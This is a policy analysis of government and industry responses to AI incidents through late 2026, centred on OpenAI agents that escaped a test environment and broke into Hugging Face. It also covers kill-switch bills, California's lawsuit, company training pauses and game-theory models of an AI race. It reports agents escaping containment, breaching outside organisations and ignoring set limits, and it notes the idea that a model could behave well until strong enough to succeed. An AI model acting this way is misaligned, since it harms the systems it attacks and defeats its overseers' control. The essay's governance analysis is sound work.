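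These laws show that legislators can regulate frontier developers without a disaster, though the signed versions don't restrict what companies can train. They also weaken the idea that an early warning necessarily produces a bigger response than an abstract argument. Two state laws came out of arguments about hypothetical incidents, and no restriction is known to have followed the espionage campaign, which was a real incident.

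### Why training was spared

One explanation is that lawmakers tend to respond to harm from a product by regulating that product. Lawmakers who hear that a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide will want the chatbot to respond differently, and a ban on training its successor would not change its responses. Regulating the product also costs less and provokes less opposition.

The Raine case supports this explanation, because the family's complaint also covered development, alleging that OpenAI had cut short safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to release it before a competitor's. California could have responded by requiring a minimum period of testing before release. SB 243 instead regulates what happens during conversations, although a company may have to retrain a model to comply.

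Another explanation is that the harms were too small. None of these incidents came close to California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Officials might consider measures after sixty deaths that they would not discuss after one, as with gun laws after the deadliest mass shootings.

But the size of the harm does not explain the differences between these cases well. One injury led California to take a company's cars off the road, while a campaign against thirty organisations led to no known restriction. The California DMV could suspend the company's permit, and the company had withheld evidence, whereas nobody in Washington had an equivalent power over Claude.

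The first explanation is convincing for a deployer's error or a product that harms its users, even if many more people died. If a hospital's AI system caused sixty deaths, officials would still focus on hospitals and the product. The explanation is much less useful for forecasting responses to misuse of a frontier model or a model acting beyond its instructions, because the espionage campaign is the only case of either kind here and it did little visible damage. A harder test would be a model that caused serious damage while its developer was still testing it, when regulators would have no product to suspend.

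## Reactions to the AI agent break-ins and the outages of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. No deaths were reported and the incident fell far short of a major disaster, but it is the closest there has been to a real test of how governments would react to a model acting beyond its instructions.

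### The break-in and later disclosures

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. The complaint describes OpenAI as saying that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI had to explain an attack that its victim already knew about, whereas Anthropic had two months to prepare its account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

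OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and has since called it a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the time. By the end of September, AI companies had admitted to several more cases, some involving government websites. In October OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

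Research on policy windows suggests that laws tend to change after people experience a problem repeatedly, so this run of incidents should have been more likely to produce a law than the July break-in alone.

### What Congress proposed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill sets triggers of ten deaths or $100 million in damage and provides for graduated orders from Homeland Security. Each order would have to be proportionate to the danger, according to Anadolu Agency. AI companies would operate the switch themselves, and the government would have no direct access to their servers.

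The bill covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. It probably would not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released and began during a test. Most of the powers Lieu and Moran proposed concern deployment, although they were responding to a failure in development.

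The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same week by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

But the secretary serves a president who opposes restrictions, and the word "imminent" would help a developer challenge a long suspension, because the company could argue that the risk was no longer imminent once it had contained the runaway agents. The power looks better suited to a halt of a few weeks than one of two years.

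The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have also begun to disagree. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Trahan now wants to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

Other legislators proposed making AI developers and users liable. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said companies should answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Most other Republicans at the hearing wanted to talk about staying ahead of China. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, and would leave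 courts to divide the blame between them (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for testing before release. Henrys notes in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Warner had proposed this before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. His wider plan for AI, also from July, includes a bill under which the government's standards institute, NIST, would lead the testing and verification of models. The break-in gave him a new argument for an existing proposal, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

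The most restrictive proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. The pause could be short, because a president who disliked it would have reason to set up the agency quickly. It could also last for years if Congress could not agree on the agency's powers.

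### Why none of it passed

By mid-September, the House had one week left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had almost gone.

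That same day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The procedure needed unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried the mandate would cover everything from search engines to medical software. Kennedy's bill was mild, since it let companies decide when to use the switch.

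The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended, but in early December WPXI reported that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill. Legislators had not agreed whether federal rules should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI.

The timing of the break-in explains some of this, since the July incidents left Congress only a few working weeks to act. The new Congress will have more time, but Giella reports that Trump has threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats send him their bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to push Congress towards light regulation, which he would welcome.

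### The White House accord

In July the White House said only that Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation. In August it gave a few companies the outline of a voluntary security framework but did not publish it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see it.

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It calls for internal controls and for internal and outside auditors to assess safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and doesn't limit what the companies may train.

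An accord like this could weaken the case for a law, because opponents can say that the industry is already acting. It could also make a later law easier to write, because legislators could require what six companies have already promised. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told the September hearing that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

### California's laws and lawsuit

California did pass laws in early September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The first requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The second requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither law would be much use after a disaster in 2027, and neither includes the shutdown requirement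 from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, challenges practices central to developing frontier models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed signs that its agents had been escaping for weeks. He calls this a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

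OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In his statement, Bonta counted the attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

A judge could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests models without any new law, much as officials used existing powers against ChatGPT and Cruise in 2023. But California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the injury, whereas Bonta took almost four months to file a complaint that a court may take years to decide. He also didn't ask for a halt to more capable models, so an order would more likely require OpenAI to contain and monitor its experiments better.

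California has a financial reason to stop there. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued anyway, which suggests that dependence on an industry does not prevent enforcement, though it may well limit what officials ask for.

### Pauses at the companies

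Only the companies themselves stopped any frontier training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. This included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI said in a September post, *Path to Astra*, that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

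On 20 September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI tightened security and had teams of agents look for ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted 11 days at most.

Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. Shelving a release restricts only deployment, so OpenAI could go on training the model and using it internally.

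The condition for ending the September pause resembled the one for deepwater drilling in 2010, because OpenAI had to improve containment but did not have to prove that its models would behave. Unlike in 2010, the company itself judged whether it had met the condition, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval for its repair of the 737 MAX. Three weeks after the restart, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

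After a deadlier incident, a developer would probably pause within days, if only because its lawyers would insist. That might reduce the pressure on governments during the few weeks when a law would be easiest to pass. A government could make the pause mandatory by order and decide when it ends, but no American official tried this in 2026.

### How much the break-in caused

People in the AI industry also raised concerns in the same months. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

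The dates help separate some of the causes. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill before any of this, and said the break-in was the reason for it. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, before Coxon resigned. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which calls for NIST guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, and California's lawsuit both cite the Hugging Face attack directly. The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with hacking by agents, which had hardly been an issue before July.

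The FRONTIER Act is less clearly a reaction to the break-in. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft in June, so the break-in can't have been their original reason for writing the bill, though it may have made them introduce the bill sooner.

By contrast, the Senate talks between Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were largely a response to Coxon's resignation, according to LaCasse. This claim needs some caution because LaCasse cites Semafor, which relied on unnamed people who knew about the negotiations. If they were right, one employee's warning influenced the Republican leader of the Senate more than a real attack did. That would fit with how California and New York wrote their frontier laws before 2026, in response to arguments about future harm.

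The White House accord came after the break-in, the resignation, the essay and the disclosures about government websites, and nobody can say which of these events mattered most. They weren't independent either. Coxon and Amodei may have received more attention because agents had already broken into another company.

### Data centres and the midterms

Polls differ widely on how much AI influenced votes in the midterm elections on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

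Both could be right, because a voter can call five issues "major" and still have voted because of the price of petrol. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of runaway agents. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 76% of the poll's respondents would oppose a data centre in their own community.

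Local votes are better evidence of what people wanted to stop. The side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Democrats who had campaigned partly for a moratorium on data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The break-in explains little of this opposition, because the main complaints were about energy prices and jobs, and Democrats had taken up the issue about a year before the election.

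These votes could still slow frontier development more than anything Congress did about the break-in. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. But companies can build in other states, and analysts expect tighter regulation more than bans. Some construction may also continue after a state promises to stop it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost in Texas, had already said the state would stop issuing permits, but an advocacy group found that it was still issuing some.

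Congress has moved faster on AI's electricity use than on runaway models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, although senators can vote to advance a bill without supporting the final version. Legislators who wanted to act quickly after an AI disaster might find it easier to restrict data centres than AI models.

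### The outages of November

In mid-November, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA's classified internal network within several days. Trump said "It's fine," and officials denied that a cyberattack had caused the failures. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed the many companies and institutions that were patching and upgrading old systems.

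Clayton's explanation is compatible with an indirect role for AI. Warner said that AI was finding flaws in enormous numbers of systems at once, and that companies and agencies had to patch them immediately, which strained systems not built for that pace. On this account, people broke their own systems while hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and no agent attacked them.

The account is plausible but fits some of the failures better than others. Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers under certain loads. Neither the bug nor the defect had to come from a rushed patch. The FAA's explanations kept changing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the agency's new AI tool had played no part, but four days after flights stopped he also said the root cause was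 still unclear.

Marcus Rogers, who runs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies that didn't know what caused their failures could be sure it wasn't an attack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely, but impossible to rule out, that a common agent was behind all the failures. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". His argument is weaker than it sounds, because large systems fail often, and reporters look harder for other failures after five in a week.

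Many people were ready to suspect AI anyway. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the FBI had just warned that criminals were using an AI tool to automate attacks. A reporter asked Newsom whether Californians should stock up on food and toilet paper.

The political response was small for an event that halted flights nationwide. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, demanded that the administration brief Congress, and supporters of kill switches renewed their campaign. But the AI Kill Switch Act applies only when an AI system does something unintended. If a person had caused the halt by installing a bad patch, Homeland Security would have had no model to shut down, even if the damage far exceeded $100 million.

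Restricting the models that find flaws might even have made things worse, since attackers could still use their own models to look for the same flaws. The more natural remedies were slower patching and better backup systems. When the cause of a disaster is disputed, governments can spend money on infrastructure without deciding whether AI was to blame.

Congress may be a little better prepared to judge the cause next time. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members, plans to assess what happened whenever AI systems malfunction. However, it would rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, the same people who gave the changing explanations in November.

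### Scale, durability and target after five months

| Response | Target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly deployment of the largest commercial models | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment and internal use | Not passed; sponsors divided over state laws |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Developers and operators of agents | Not passed |
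| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Frontier development | Not passed |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls and audits | Signed, but voluntary |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessment and auditing of frontier models | Signed; main dates in 2028 and 2029 |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI's development and testing | Awaiting a decision |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |

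There was almost no binding reaction. No American government ordered any company to stop training, and the new laws came from one state. The pauses stopped real work at two of the leading companies, but only for days or weeks. Most of the other measures have not yet started, so it is too early to judge how long they will last.

The target of government action changed more. After the harms of 2023 to 2025, officials regulated products and their users. After July 2026, a bipartisan bill included a power to suspend development, and a state sued over how a company tests unreleased models. The target probably changed because responsibility was unusually easy to assign. OpenAI had built the models, designed the test and failed to notice the escape, and there was no hospital or careless customer to blame. If a disaster involved a separate deployer, governments might focus on deployment again.

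It is hard to say how well these reactions predict the response to a disaster with dozens of deaths. A legislature that did little when nobody was hurt might still act if sixty people died, and some of the legislative text it would need now exists. The Sanders–Casar bill has wording for a pause, and the FRONTIER Act has wording for an emergency order. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and has a budget of at least $1 million. None of the three existed in this form when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

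Opponents of a halt also gained arguments in the same months. They can point to the accord and to pauses that ended without another reported disaster, and they can argue that companies need capable models to find flaws before attackers do. Trump could use any of these arguments to justify vetoing a restriction, and most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing already sounded inclined to agree with him.

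## Forecasts, models and arguments about an AI disaster

People worried about AI were arguing about how governments would react to a disaster years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum. In a post there, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022) predicted a strong reaction if an AI laboratory was at fault.

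### The prediction of a strong reaction

People who doubted that governments would react strongly often cited COVID-19, which killed millions of people without making governments prepare properly for the next pandemic. lc instead compared an AI disaster with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. lc argued that voters don't expect their government to prevent every natural outbreak, but they think a reactor should never melt down, and they would also think a company's AI should never kill people.

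lc described a scenario in which a large technology company sells an AI agent that customers install in household devices, infrastructure and military equipment. A group of agents then openly kills many people. Everybody knows who made them, so politicians compete to condemn the company. The company closes its AI research, and Congress sets up a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. If regulation were at the strict end, AI companies would face the same sort of obstacles as a new nuclear fusion company.

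American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, which weakens the nuclear comparison. lc also argued that American and British law could slow research everywhere, as long as the relevant researchers lived in those two countries and no other country could take over the work. Those conditions hold less well in 2026, when Chinese companies also train highly capable models.

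The scenario also leaves no doubt about who was to blame. Another forum user, Donald Hobson, imagined a less clear case, in which a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts blame an AI system for hacking the controls, while others blame human hackers or terrorists. A year later the evidence points to AI, but the story is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was.

Rob Bensinger replied to lc that the title was too confident. He thought a disaster could plausibly speed AI up or slow it down overall. He was more confident that a disaster wouldn't make a civilisation that was failing badly at AI safety start handling it well, unless it was already close to doing so. He and lc agreed on this, and lc expected restrictions to delay the most dangerous AI only a little. They disagreed about whether governments would impose heavy costs on AI companies.

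### How a disaster could speed AI up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt frontier AI development, but they advise against waiting for a disaster to prompt a halt. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would not attack so clumsily that survivors could learn from it. Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame the disaster on that weakness.

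If a terrorist tricked a model into helping design a pathogen, the developer could say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick, and that the country now needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Biodefence research grew after the anthrax letters, which makes this believable. The argument would be harder to make if a model had acted beyond its instructions, because few people would trust a more capable version of an agent that had just escaped.

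Yudkowsky and Soares also point to gain-of-function research, which some people suspected had caused the pandemic but which was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025. Eleven months later, the United States barred federal funding for the riskiest work. Their example now suggests that governments can react late and only partially.

Even a minor AI disaster could provoke a harsh reaction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use an AI disaster in the same way. This fits Kingdon's view that a crisis helps whoever has a proposal ready.

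Some campaigners for a pause think the public also needs to be prepared. If an AI system that ran intensive-care equipment killed patients in many hospitals, one hospital might report a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. But the outages of November 2026 suggest that people may now make the opposite mistake, since many suspected AI before there was any evidence.

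Others argued in 2026 that a disaster isn't necessary for governments to act, because politicians would treat AI as seriously as a possible war once they understood that the first serious disaster could kill everybody, including them. Governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but the United States and the Soviet Union then built thousands of them. California and New York passed frontier AI laws in response to warnings alone, but those laws don't limit what companies can train.

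### Planning to use an accident

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat a worldwide ban on making AI more powerful as one of four ways humanity could survive. They recommend using AI accidents to win support for it. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, and they see three obstacles to it: people would have to agree that AI threatens humanity, companies and states would still profit from continuing, and no country could safely stop alone. An accident would mostly help with the first.

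Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that the plan would work. If an AI system killed only a few people, those who profit from it could call the deaths a technical glitch, and if it killed a great many, it might be too late to regain control. There might also be no useful accident, because a dangerous model might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. They also think it is probably wrong to let accidents happen in order to build support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they want people to be ready when an accident occurs, and that nothing in their proposal supports causing or allowing one.

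The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason to think accidents are more likely than calm deliberation to make governments act. Even a cautious government that refused any choice with a serious chance of grave harm might never find a reason to stop if it judged models one at a time, because each new model adds only a little risk to the last one. She also warns that some dangers build up without a visible accident. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules.

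Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on anger over job losses rather than on accidents. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses could demand an international ban, and nobody could dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that supporters of a ban might favour faster automation for a while, because gradual job losses would let governments calm people with small concessions. They accept that this could provoke an authoritarian backlash or increase the number of skilled, angry people willing to misuse AI.

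Cappelen and colleagues reply that labour unrest has usually delayed the adoption of machines without stopping it. Their one lasting exception is a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Discontented American workers would also have little influence over Chinese policy. AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely. A disaster in 2030 might therefore lead to a weaker restriction on deployment than an identical disaster in 2027.

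Sterri and Skjelbred argue that banning only the deployment of AI could make matters worse. Investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end, and companies would then release much more capable models all at once, without having tested them gradually in the real world.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose preparing for a halt to frontier AI development before most people want one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that countries would need to halt development together, including a way to monitor advanced chips. Officials in Italy and California acted against ChatGPT and Cruise, respectively, within weeks because they already had the power to do so, which is a good reason to think such preparation would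 matter.

### A model of the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. In his model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. He has the United States and China in mind. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

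- V is the value of AGI that works safely.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each player.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy.
- S is the follower's share of V.

The expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe costs both players the same amount, so (1 − π)D appears in both lines. It disappears when a player subtracts one payoff from the other to decide whether leading is better:

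leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A player therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Let V be 30 and I be 10, in trillions of dollars. The table shows what happens if a warning shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 instead of 100.

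| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 | 24 − 200 − 10 = −186 |
| Follower's payoff | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 14 | 14 |
| V above which a player prefers to lead | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| V above which the leader expects a gain | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Each player expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. Tan calls the range between the last two rows the "suicide region". A more frightening disaster widens this region without making either player more willing to wait.

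### What drives the result

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway, with the same risk. The players never consider the case where neither deploys, in which both would get zero in the example, which is better than −6. If each could trust the other to wait, neither would have a reason to deploy. A larger D would strengthen an agreement to wait, because the leader would lose 186 instead of 6 by breaking it. A warning shot could therefore help a great deal if the two governments could verify a halt.

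Tan discusses a model of this kind by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, in which restraint can last if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the players while both are far from AGI. But if monitoring showed that one was about to reach AGI, the other might rush out an unsafe system.

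A warning shot might also change π, which does not cancel out. If a disaster convinced both players that AGI had only a 30% chance of being safe, the advantage of leading would be 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1, and both would wait. Even in this model, a disaster can deter players by showing that nobody knows how to make AGI safe. But the effect is small if the prize is large enough. With V at 300, the players would keep racing until π fell below about 3%.

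Players may also trust their own safety work more than their rival's. If each thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, each expects to gain an extra 0.1 × D by leading. This gain is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000, so a frightening disaster would speed up the race. American officials might reason this way after an accident in a Chinese laboratory, just as Sputnik led their predecessors to spend more on rockets.

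### What liability changes

Liability prevents the cancellation because only the leader pays it. Tan proposes that a developer deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In his equation, he multiplies the deposit by the chance that the AGI is unsafe, here 20%. With D at 100 and V at 30, a deposit of more than 70 would lower the leader's payoff from −6 to below −20, making waiting the better choice.

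The deposit must be 200, or twice D, to stop every deployment that leaves the two players worse off in total, because each loses 100 in the catastrophe. With that deposit, the value of V at which a player prefers to lead rises from 12.5 to 62.5. Giving the follower 40% of the prize would have the same effect.

The equation doesn't quite match the proposal, because Tan says that the developer forfeits the deposit for any uncertified deployment, whether or not harm follows. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 40 would deter as much as a 20% chance of losing 200. The smaller deposit makes the idea more practical than his "double liability rule" suggests, although he accepts that nobody could post collateral for the destruction of the world. He thinks deposits would work best for severe but survivable disasters.

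The model has no government above its two players, so it is unclear who would collect deposits from the United States or China, though Congress could require them from American companies racing each other. Tan accepts that a warning shot would work if it led regulators to adopt such rules. His model therefore describes what competitors would do without new rules and cannot predict whether a disaster would make governments adopt them.

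### Turning an argument into a probability

A forecast that governments would "substantially curtail" AI research is hard to score, because people could later disagree about whether it had come true. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk that AI will destroy humanity, counting near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They divide the risk into steps and estimate how likely each step is if the previous ones have happened. The same method works for a government's reaction. The percentages below are invented to illustrate it.

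| Step after a major AI disaster | Doubtful forecaster | Confident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Officials mainly blame a frontier model | 60% | 80% |
| Government then adopts a binding restriction within a year | 60% | 80% |
| The restriction covers frontier development | 30% | 50% |
| It binds for at least six months | 40% | 60% |
| All four | 4% | 19% |

The forecasters differ by only 20 percentage points at each step, but one's final probability is more than four times the other's. Asking forecasters only for the final number would hide where they disagree. Both final probabilities also apply only if a disaster has happened. If the chance of a disaster in a given year were 10%, the chance of a disaster followed by such a restriction would be between 0.4% and 2%.

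The method can miss other routes to the same outcome. The philosopher Leonard Dung criticized the estimate by Cappelen and colleagues for this, and they accepted the criticism in principle. For example, frontier development could also slow because lenders withdrew or a president privately pressed companies to stop, and the table includes neither route.

### How much delay a halt would buy

Even a binding halt might delay AI by less than its official length. Researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace, a complete six-month halt would mean 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 fewer doublings, a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. At the end of the halt, models that could otherwise have handled 45-hour tasks would be limited to 16-hour ones.

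Three things would shrink that loss:

- Exemptions. A law might stop large training runs but let companies improve existing models, or let the armed forces continue. If half of normal progress went on, the halt would cost only 0.75 doublings.
- Foreign developers. If a Chinese company was three months behind and kept going, it would pass the old American frontier halfway through the halt. The world's best model would end up three months later than it would have been, and it would be Chinese.
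- Catch-up. Companies could install chips and plan experiments during the halt, then move faster afterwards. If task length doubled every three months for the next six months, they would recover half a doubling.

| Six-month halt | Doublings lost | Task length shorter by a factor of | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and worldwide, measured when it ends | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6 months |
| Half of normal progress continues | 0.75 | 1.7 | 3 months |
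| Foreign developer three months behind continues | 0.75 | 1.7 | 3 months |
| Complete, but with six months of catch-up afterwards | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4 months |
| Half of progress continues, then six months of catch-up | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1 month |

The factor depends on the assumed pace. If task length doubled every seven months, a complete halt would reduce it by a factor of only 1.8, although the delay would still be six months. A foreign developer more than six months behind would not reduce the delay, and one that relied on copying American models might slow down too. The size of the American lead is therefore one of the most important numbers in the forecast, and governments are likely to dispute it.

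By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's pause in September 2026, which lasted 11 days at most, left the company's task length no more than about 6% shorter than it would otherwise have been. A nine-month stop, as long as the actual interruption to deepwater drilling in 2010, would reduce task length by a factor of nearly five if it covered every country and had no exemptions. But Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of research to make advanced AI development safe enough to resume. In their view, a halt of a few months would be useful mainly as time to negotiate a much longer one.
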